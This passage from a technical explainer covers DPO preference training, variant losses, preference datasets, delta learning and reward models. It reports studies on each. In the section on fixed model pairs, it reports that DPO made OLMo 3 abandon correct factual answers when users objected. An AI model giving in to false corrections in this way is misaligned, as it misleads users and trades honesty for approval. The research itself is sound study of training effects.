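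For longer answers, the internal states along the way matter as well. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how much a pair will push its own chosen answer down, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_k h^{w}_k,\ \sum_k h^{l}_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^{w}_k\Big\|^2$$

Here h_k is the vector representing the model's internal state just before it writes the kth token, w and l mark the chosen and rejected answers, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. To test the score, they used it to sort the pairs in UltraFeedback, then trained on 512 pairs at a time from different parts of the ranking. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen answers lost, though at the low end of the ranking they gained probability. The number of edits separating the two answers, which earlier work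 had proposed as a warning sign, barely predicted these changes.

Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to each request and was trained on its own pairs, with refusals marked as better. On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate instead fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rates for unseen requests fell by similar amounts. Both models already refused most of the time, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals and a reward model had picked the better one. Training on those pairs made the rejected refusal less likely, and the preferred refusal became less likely along with it.

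Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates. Adding a loss term that rewards the chosen answer's likelihood also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates further. The filter has to be strict, because refusal rates fell again when it kept more than about 15% of the pairs. The experiment was an unusually hard case, with small models and pairs that mostly offered no real choice. Models routinely get better at following instructions under DPO, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often harmless for that task.

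### Longer answers count for more

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a long answer can move the margin further than a short one. Suppose the chosen answer has 500 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The chosen answer's log-probability rises by 5 and the rejected answer's by 1, so at a β of 0.1 the margin is 0.4. This is larger than the margin in the worked example, yet the policy has learned nothing about which tokens are better. If the lengths are swapped, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.01 gives the same margin but also makes the chosen answer less likely.

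*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length and introduces LD-DPO, which reduces the effect of wordiness on an answer's likelihood. Models trained with LD-DPO wrote answers 10–40% shorter and still scored better than those trained with existing methods, especially on reasoning. This suggests that ordinary DPO had been adding words that didn't improve the answers.

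Automatic judges can hide the problem. Rafailov and colleagues found that when GPT-4 was prompted only to pick the better summary, it chose longer and more repetitive ones than people did. It picked DPO's summaries over PPO's in 47% of comparisons, while people picked them in 58%. When the prompt also included conciseness as a criterion, GPT-4's figure rose to 54%. Newer benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 therefore report a length-corrected win rate.

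### Answers that appear in no pair

When the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers must gain it, and the DPO loss has no term for those answers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers and one preference pair.

| | Answer 1 (chosen) | Answer 2 (rejected) | Answer 3 (in no pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
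| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever answer 2 has zero probability, no matter how the rest is divided between the other two answers. PPO can't reach the middle row, because the KL penalty is infinite for any answer to which the reference model gives zero probability. Real language models give every answer at least a tiny probability, so this example is an extreme case.

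Xu and colleagues then trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each, and left many answers out of the preference pairs. DPO raised the probability of one absent answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model used for PPO also overrated some absent answers, but the KL penalty kept them rare in this test because it applies to any answer PPO samples.

A DPO step can change the probability of an answer that is absent from the data, because all answers share the same weights. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, "Yes" gained probability from a pair that contained only "No" and "Never". Pan and colleagues present a theorem that a DPO step leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if the answer is absent from the data, which can't be true of language models in general. The weaker point behind the theorem is still correct, since DPO has no way to search for a good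 answer that no pair contains.

According to Xu and colleagues, DPO does better when the answers in the preference data resemble what the model itself would write. A developer can increase the resemblance by first fine-tuning the model on the chosen answers, and also by labelling fresh answers from the model as it changes.

### What the variants change

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to the DPO loss, many of them to fix these problems. In the table, the subscripts w and l mark the chosen and rejected answers. For each answer, Δ is the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, L is its log-probability under the policy, and n is its length in tokens.

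| Method | Loss for one pair | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β(Δ_w − Δ_l)) | |
| IPO | (Δ_w − Δ_l − 1/(2β))² | A fixed target for the gap |
| SimPO | −log σ(β(L_w/n_w − L_l/n_l) − m) | No reference model, averages per token, a required margin m |
| Length-normalized DPO | −log σ(β(Δ_w/n_w − Δ_l/n_l)) | Averages per token |
| DPO with a likelihood term | −log σ(β(Δ_w − Δ_l)) − αL_w | A reward for the chosen answer's own likelihood |

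*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) as a response to overfitting. If labellers always choose the yeast answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training keeps widening it without limit. IPO instead minimizes the squared difference between the gap and a target. At a β of 0.1 the target is 5, so training widens a gap of 3 and narrows a gap of 8.

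However, the target is relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than the target, a policy can reach a perfect IPO loss and still assign the rejected answer a higher probability. IPO also depends only on the gap, so it doesn't prevent displacement, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with it. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when the pairs leave some answers out, a policy that minimizes the IPO loss can be arbitrarily far from the reference model.

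Simple Preference Optimization, from *SimPO* (2024), uses the average log-probability per token as the reward. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains this choice by noting that DPO can give the chosen answer a higher implicit reward while the policy remains more likely to write the rejected one, whereas SimPO makes the two rankings agree. SimPO also saves the memory a reference model takes up, although a DPO program can save as much by running the reference model separately.

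Length-normalized DPO makes a smaller change. It keeps the reference model and divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. In the example with 500 and 100 tokens, both averages rise by 0.01, so the margin is zero, as it should be. Averages are far smaller than sums, so β has to be larger.

The added likelihood term directly counters displacement. The two cases from the worked example had equal losses without it, but now their losses differ by 5α because the chosen answer's log-probability is 5 higher in one than in the other. However, the term can also make the model perform worse. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which normally combines a preference loss with a likelihood term. Starting from an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO reached a length-controlled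 win rate of 13.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with the likelihood term and 24.1% without it. DPO reached 23.4%. They didn't run the same test on DPO itself, and a likelihood term with a smaller weight might do less harm.

### How much the choice of loss matters

Papers that introduce a variant usually report that it beats DPO. According to *ConfPO* (2025), SimPO makes clear gains on two benchmarks of general requests, but many other variants have no consistent advantage. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that uneven tuning explained many of the claims, so they trained with eight losses from the same SFT starting point and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each.

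On Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter Llama won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o when trained with any of seven of the eight losses, and 87.2% when trained with the eighth, ASFT. Tuning β had raised ASFT's score by 43.4 points, about eight times the gap between the best and worst losses after tuning.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found larger differences when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, which all depend on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, scored 19.0 to 21.5 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, with margins of error of around two points. Four losses that separately raise the chosen answer's probability and lower the rejected answer's scored 13.5 to 17.3. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B. This is a little surprising, because losses that treat the answers separately do penalize displacement, a fall in the chosen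 answer's probability. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that these losses use up the model's capacity on pairs it already ranks correctly. Their result also fits the view that displacement is often harmless outside safety training.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared 20 versions of DPO on grade-school mathematics, with five runs each on a Qwen 2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO did best at 53.9%, but after a correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored highest, at 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for SFT.

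These rankings might change with different settings or scoring. Li used default settings for the variants, and with SimPO's β at 0.1 and its margin at 0.5, the chosen answer would need to be about 150 times as likely per token as the rejected one to meet the margin. The *SimPO* paper reports that a β of 10 works better in some settings, which would reduce the required difference to 5% per token. The result at 7 billion parameters also depends heavily on answer format. When Li's scoring program accepted answers in any format, SimPO lost 4.9 points and SFT gained 3.9, so SimPO's lead shrank from 9.4 points to about 0.6.

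A bug also left many runs with the same data order regardless of their random seed. Li fixed it and reran five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, and their ranking stayed the same. Li estimates that the choice of loss function changes results by about one percentage point, but the 20 averages range from 11.5 points below DPO to 4.1 above it. The runs vary too much to rule out a real gain of a few points for the best variants.

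In the tuned runs, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO finish within a few points of one another on the same pairs, so a developer who already uses one of them has little to gain from switching. Pan and colleagues kept the DPO loss and changed the pairs, and found that improving the chosen answers consistently produced better models. Neither comparison shows whether the loss matters less than the data. Testing that would require training the same model with each loss on several preference datasets and scoring every result on the same tests.

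## Which preference data work best?

When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO separately on different preference datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. But the datasets differ in who wrote the answers, who judged them and the tasks in the prompts, so the ranking alone doesn't show why the best ones worked well.

### Where the pairs come from

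The most direct way to get preferences is to ask people. For HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), which Anthropic released in 2022, crowdworkers chatted with an AI assistant and picked the more helpful of the two replies it offered at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies, and the less harmful reply in each pair became the chosen answer. Chatbot Arena relies on volunteers, who put a question to two anonymous models on its website and vote for the answer they prefer.

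Votes on public forums are far more plentiful. Ivison and colleagues drew 500,000 pairs from Stack Exchange and another 500,000 from SHP-2, which also includes Reddit comments. Nobody has to write or label anything new, but forum posts may read nothing like an assistant's answers.

Language models can also supply both the answers and the judgements. UltraFeedback contains prompts from six existing collections, with four answers to each from a pool of 17 models ranging from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. GPT-4 scores every answer on separate aspects, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and gives it an overall score. A developer can build preference pairs from the overall score or from the average of the aspect scores, and the preferred answer may differ depending on which is used.

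In mathematics, researchers can label preference pairs by checking responses against the known solution. Ivison and colleagues used PRM800k, a collection of model-written solutions. They kept the problems that the model had solved at least once and failed at least once, and paired a correct solution with an incorrect one.

### Fourteen runs from one starting point

The table shows the 14 DPO runs on Tülu 2 13B. They cover 13 datasets, because UltraFeedback appears twice.

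| Dataset | Judge | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, aspect scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Model | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
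| StackExchange | Votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | Model | 7,563 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | Model | 12,859 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | Votes | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | Known solution | 6,949 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| *SFT model, no pairs* | | | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
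| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Volunteers | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Volunteers | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

Preference training mostly changed how the model answers and had little effect on its factual accuracy. The best datasets added more than eight points to truthfulness and instruction following, while factuality stayed between 54.7 and 55.7 in every run, close to the SFT model's 55.4. Coding scores often fell, and training on StackExchange lowered them from 45.1 to 39.6, even though many questions on the site are about programming.

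Training on more pairs didn't reliably improve results. HelpSteer matched HH-RLHF with a seventeenth as many pairs. Ivison and colleagues cut three of the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback. Models trained on them with DPO averaged 58.4 for Nectar, 57.8 for HH-RLHF and 56.7 for StackExchange. All three scored below UltraFeedback, so its lead doesn't come from its size.

The researchers credit UltraFeedback's lead partly to aspect-by-aspect scoring, which HelpSteer also uses. The clearest evidence comes from two UltraFeedback runs with the same prompts and pool of answers. The run using aspect scores finished 0.7 points ahead, which is a small difference for a single pair of runs. HelpSteer's good result for its size could equally come from its prompts or answers.

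The ranking also doesn't clearly show that model judges are better than human ones, because most of these datasets differ in their answers as well as their judges. AlpacaFarm comes closest to isolating the effect of the judge. Training on its GPT-4 labels gave a score 0.7 points higher than training on its human labels, but there were twice as many GPT-4 labels.

Both versions of the Chatbot Arena data raised instruction following by more than six points, but the 2024 version cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. Volunteers who only vote against refusals could cause the same drop, because the safety score also rewards refusing harmful requests.

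### Taking UltraFeedback apart

To find out why UltraFeedback did so well, Ivison and colleagues divided its 17 models into three groups by their average GPT-4 score. From each group they built 10,000 pairs, with the group's best answer as the chosen one and a random lower-scoring answer as the rejected one. Training on pairs from the strong group, led by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 58.1 for the middle group and 57.5 for the weak group.

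They conclude that GPT-4's choice of winner matters more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers. But the experiment varied only the writing models and kept the same judge, so it provides evidence about the models' strength but not about the effect of the judge's choice. The strong models' average scores range from 4.12 to 4.50 on a five-point scale, and the weak models' from 2.57 to 3.44. Pairs from the strong group therefore had better answers but probably smaller differences between them, and these two effects may have cancelled out.

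The source of the prompts mattered more. Pairs from Flan V2, a collection of standard language tasks, gave an average of 58.9, and those from the UltraChat dialogues gave 58.6. ShareGPT, a set of users' conversations with ChatGPT, did best on instruction following but lowered safety to 87.5. Five of the six sources came first in at least one category, which supports mixing them. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose 811 prompts left even truthfulness slightly below the SFT score. Ivison and colleagues removed these prompts from their main runs because TruthfulQA is one of the benchmarks. No subset came near the full set's 61.0, but all of them were much smaller.

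### Good answers or a good contrast?

Pan and colleagues concluded instead that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a 2024 model built on Llama 3.1, and used a separate reward model to rank five answers to each prompt.

When the rejected answer was always the worst, improving the chosen answer from the fourth-best to the best raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always the best, changing the rejected answer from the worst to the second-best lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%. The first comparison also widens the gap within each pair, so Pan and colleagues built six more datasets to separate the effect of answer quality from the effect of the gap. The scores in the table come from the reward model, and higher is better.

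| Average score of chosen answers | Average gap to rejected answers | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Narrowing the gap between chosen and rejected answers lowered the win rate by at most 1.4 points when the chosen answers stayed the same. Using worse chosen answers lowered it by 8.7 points, with the gap held at about 3.5. Even the worst dataset produced a much higher win rate than the SFT model's 12.7%.

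*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) argues that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it would write itself. A small demonstration used a 3-billion-parameter Llama that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model learned to turn almost every word into a heading. SFT trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, whereas DPO trains it to favor what distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one, in this case more headings, and can push it well beyond the number in either.

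They then tested this on general ability. A small model wrote every chosen answer and an even smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one, with no human or GPT-4-style judging. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

| Preference pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
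| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own mix, from much stronger models | | 63.0 |

GPT-4o rated the chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B at 3.98 on a five-point scale and those in Tülu 3's own mix at 4.44, but training on either set gave about the same results. Geng and colleagues next tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the rating gap between the two models' answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better chosen answers helped until they were about as good as those of the model being trained, and made little difference after that.

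A proof for a simple classifier shows why this can work. Let θ* be the perfect classifier and θ_c and θ_r the teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels, all written as vectors of length one. Training moves the student roughly along θ_c − θ_r, and the part of that movement that points towards θ* is

$$\langle \theta_c-\theta_r,\ \theta^*\rangle=\alpha_c-\alpha_r$$

where α_c and α_r are the cosines of the angles between each teacher and θ*. A larger cosine means a more accurate teacher, so the movement is in the right direction whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, however poor both are. The rest of θ_c − θ_r has nothing to do with accuracy, and it could reinforce the student's existing mistakes. In a space with very many dimensions this rarely happens, provided the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's.

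Much of the disagreement with Pan and colleagues may come from how good the chosen answers were compared with the student's. Their six datasets used UltraFeedback's original answers, written by models from 2023 and earlier, and many of the low-scoring ones were probably worse than Tülu-3-8B-SFT's own. Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of chosen answers matters when they are worse than the student's. Chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which was 11.4 points weaker than the student, produced a gain of only 2.1 points, while those from the 3B model produced 6.2.

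When the chosen answers are better than the student's, much of DPO's gain comes from imitating them. Pan and colleagues ran SFT on only their best UltraFeedback answers and reached 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as the 36.5% from DPO on the best and worst answers. DPO still scored five points higher on truthfulness and three on instruction following. Geng and colleagues found that DPO can improve a student even without better answers to imitate. They filtered UltraFeedback to keep answers from models weaker than the student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its score from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

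The results also depend on the benchmark. Pan and colleagues found a difference of 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, but only 3.0 on the knowledge test MMLU and 0.7 on the mathematics test GSM8K. Geng and colleagues average over 11 benchmarks and Ivison and colleagues over six categories, so differences in conversational style affect their results less.

In Pan and colleagues' data, moving from the second-best to the best chosen answers still added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau. But training on Geng and colleagues' weak pairs gave 36.1% on the same benchmark, about as high as Pan and colleagues' best result, though with several times as many prompts. Strong answers therefore seem to give good results reliably, but they aren't the only way to get them.

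Preference pairs in which both answers are strong can even do harm. When Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the chosen answers and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones, the student ended up worse than before training. Both answers were better than anything the student would normally write, and both became less likely during training, an effect Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement.

### The Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 mixes

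Two open projects from the Allen Institute for AI apply these ideas. Tülu 3 (2024) follows UltraFeedback's approach with newer models. OLMo 3 Instruct (2025) gets about half its preference pairs by delta learning, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

| | Tülu 3 (8B) | OLMo 3 Instruct (7B) |
|---|---|---|
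| Size | 271,000 prompts | About 260,000 pairs |
| Pairs with a model judge | All; GPT-4o scores the answers | 125,000, judged by GPT-4.1 |
| Writers of the judged answers | Strong models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, with some on-policy answers | 23 open models of varying size and ability |
| Pairs without a judge | None | 125,000, with Qwen3-32B chosen over Qwen3-0.6B |
| Conversations with several turns | Not a separate part | 10,000 synthetic pairs |

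Tülu 3 uses the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer as the rejected one. Geng and colleagues estimate that scoring the answers with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Their recipe avoids this cost and needs about 6% as much computation to generate the answers.

OLMo 3 uses delta learning differently, since its chosen answers come from a strong model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Think version, which reasons at length before answering, no longer learned anything from imitating the available answers. The developers made these answers useful again by pairing them with much worse ones.

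The Japanese project LLM-jp-4 filters its preference pairs by score and length. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), each SFT model writes several answers and the open model gpt-oss-120b scores them from 1 to 10. For helpfulness data, the developers keep a pair only if the best answer scores above 6 and beats the worst by at least 2 points. They also drop pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy doesn't learn to favor longer answers.

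### What else a fixed pair of models teaches

If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected answer, their habits also become part of the preference. Suppose the larger model uses bold headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that guessing the chosen answer from a feature like this, and tossing a coin when both answers match, succeeds with probability

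$$\mathrm{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

where p_c and p_r are the rates at which the two models show the feature. Here, headings alone would identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because every pair repeats the same difference. With many writers, a model that likes headings sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so the habit predicts less.

In the original preference mix for OLMo 2 1B, many models wrote the answers and a model judged them. Curci and colleagues made new versions of the mix, each with answers from a single pair of models. DPO on the original mix raised the trained model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while DPO on the single-pair versions lowered it by an average of 0.14 points.

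Length was an obvious shortcut for telling chosen from rejected answers in some of these pairs, since Qwen3-4B wrote longer answers than Qwen3-0.6B 82% of the time. The OLMo 2 pairs didn't differ in length this way but still gave poor results. On mathematics prompts, a simple classifier that saw only formatting could separate chosen from rejected answers well for one pair of models and perfectly for another. During training, the students ranked single-pair data correctly far more often than the original data, without getting better at the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the formatting differences and retrain, so the evidence linking those differences to poor performance is indirect.

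Another experiment used more models to write the answers but didn't add a judge. It drew answers from nine models ranked by benchmark scores. The average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2 1.5B, but Mistral 7B didn't improve. These gains were all well below those from the judged mix.

This conflicts with the result of Geng and colleagues, who matched the preference mix for OLMo 2 7B with a single pair of models, at 55.0 against 54.8. Curci and colleagues used different pairs of writers, different benchmarks and mostly smaller students. Neither group trained its own students on responses from the other's writers, so it isn't clear which difference matters. But delta learning evidently doesn't work with every pair of models from one family. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, in which pairs from two versions of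 the search model ZeroSearch lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

A model can also pick up a habit from preference data when no single pair shows it. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model switched from a correct factual answer to a wrong one when the user objected. For OLMo 3 7B, this rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Yet only 11 examples in the DPO dataset contained a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't give in to a false correction in any of them.

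The difference between the two models that wrote the answers appears to explain most of the increase. Qwen3-32B gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on the unjudged pairs alone raised the student's rate of giving in to 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers cut it to 0.6%. Across 15 students trained on answers from different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation.

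Pan and colleagues' formula from the previous section would predict this, since the chosen answers came from the model that gives in more often. SFT on the same chosen answers produced less than half the increase. The judged pairs also raised the rate, but by less, perhaps because GPT-4.1 tends to pick answers from larger models, which give in more often. For Tülu 3, the original judged mix slightly lowered the rate, while a version with all its answers rewritten by the two Qwen3 models more than doubled it.

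### Wrong labels and smaller datasets

Many preference labels are wrong, though nobody knows exactly how many. *PORT* (2026) cites estimates that 20–40% of the labels in common datasets are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) compared the labels of 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs with an independent reward model's rankings and found that 22.9% differed. That figure is not an exact error rate, because the reward model also makes mistakes and some pairs have no clear winner.

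DPO tolerates some random errors in preference labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, a 2026 paper, flipped some of the labels and measured how often the trained model beat its SFT starting point. In one test, DPO's win rate fell from 85.4% to 80.4% with a fifth of the labels flipped and to 69.8% with two fifths flipped. Dr. DPO, a variant that gives less weight to pairs that look mislabeled, had win rates of 88.2% and 81.6% at the same two noise levels.

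Geng and colleagues' use of model size to label pairs is consistent with this. These labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of their best pairs, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o lowered the student's average score only from 63.4 to 62.9. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but the shortcuts in single-pair data don't, because they always favour the same side.

Even correct final answers may matter less than they seem to. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, Nemotron-8B, on pairs of solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems. They tried every combination of correct and incorrect solutions, including pairs in which an incorrect solution was labelled as better than a correct one. Every combination raised the model's score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The usual pairs, with the correct solution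 labelled as better than the incorrect one, raised it most.

Lee and colleagues take this to mean that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But even the reversed pairs helped, so these small gains may instead come from something common to all four runs, such as the extra training on mathematical text.

Their selection experiment is better evidence for choosing pairs by their reasoning. They had gpt-oss-120b rate each solution on five qualities, including whether each step followed from the last, and kept the pairs whose ratings differed most. Training on 5,000 selected pairs matched or beat training on all 16,500. Selecting pairs by the difference in how well their steps followed from one another helped most consistently.

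Selection also works on general preference data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) labelled the pairs in five open datasets by prompt quality, difficulty, task and reward, and used the labels to build a mix called UltraMix. It is 30% smaller than Tülu 3's mix and gave better results in tests with eight models on 14 benchmarks. Researchers have to compare versions of the data by training a model on each one because, as *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) points out, there is no set of known correct preferences to check a filter against. If a filter improves one model's scores, it may have removed wrong labels, or only pairs that didn't suit that model.

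## How is a reward model built?

PPO needs a score for every answer the policy writes, including answers unlike any a labeller has seen. To produce these scores, developers usually build a reward model by taking a trained language model, changing its output layer and training it further on preference pairs.

### A language model with a single output

A language model's output layer normally turns its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far, into a probability for every possible next token. Ivison and colleagues replace the layer with a regression head, which outputs one number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual version, in which the head multiplies each number in the final hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

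$$r(x,y)=\langle u,\ h_{x,y}\rangle$$

Here h_{x,y} is the hidden state at the last token, after the model has processed the prompt and the whole answer, and u is the vector of the head's weights. A head on Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,096 weights, so nearly everything the reward model can detect depends on the network underneath. Training usually adjusts that network along with the head.

For each pair, the training program scores both answers and minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, the same loss from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO:

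$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the yeast answer 1.2 and the flour answer 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller chooses the yeast answer is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731. If the labeller does choose it, the loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.313. Widening the gap to 3 raises the probability to 0.953 and cuts this loss to 0.049. If the labeller had chosen the flour answer when the gap was 1, the loss would have been 1.313.

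The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it. The number added could even be different for every prompt. A score of 3 for an answer about bread and 2 for an answer about taxes therefore doesn't show that the bread answer is better. Similar prompts often get scores in similar ranges because the same network scores them, but training doesn't guarantee this. PPO still works fairly well, since the value model learns what reward to expect for each prompt. But a rule such as "keep every answer that scores above 2" can keep bad answers to some prompts and discard good answers to others.

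Scores from different reward models are even harder to compare. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favour text from the language model they started from. Score ranges varied too much to compare directly, so each reward model ranked eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked their own starting model's answers slightly higher than other reward models did.

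Researchers usually measure a reward model by its accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. The RewardBench 2 benchmark is harder because, for most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The prompts cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several equally good answers.

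### Which model to start from

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models to compare starting models, data and settings. The table shows the best run for each of several starting models, all trained on the same combination of two preference mixes.

| Starting model | Average on RewardBench 2 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 64.9 | 61.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 68.2 | 57.9 |
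| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 68.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 |
| Tülu 3 70B, after SFT | 72.2 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1 | 69.9 |

Increasing the starting model from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the reward model's benchmark score by 3.3 points for Llama Instruct and 4.0 for Tülu. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than the base model of the same size added 7.9 points. The table may understate the benefit of size, because Malik and colleagues tried fewer settings on the 70B models. Strengths also carry over from the starting model. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is good at mathematics, and the reward model built on it beat both 70B reward models on the benchmark's mathematics section.

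The two mixes had different strengths. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a reward model trained on Tülu 3's 270,000 preference pairs scored 75.4 on factuality and 76.2 on staying on topic. One trained on an 80,000-pair mix from the Chinese company Skywork AI scored 62.5 and 92.3. Training on both mixes kept most of each advantage, with scores of 74.3 and 90.7. The combination had the highest average for every starting model tested with all three options.

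### How long to train

Developers usually train a reward model for one epoch (one pass over the data) because it can memorize which answers won. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model, describes a catastrophic collapse on a second pass. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's developers tried training a 72-billion-parameter reward model for longer but got the best results from a single epoch.

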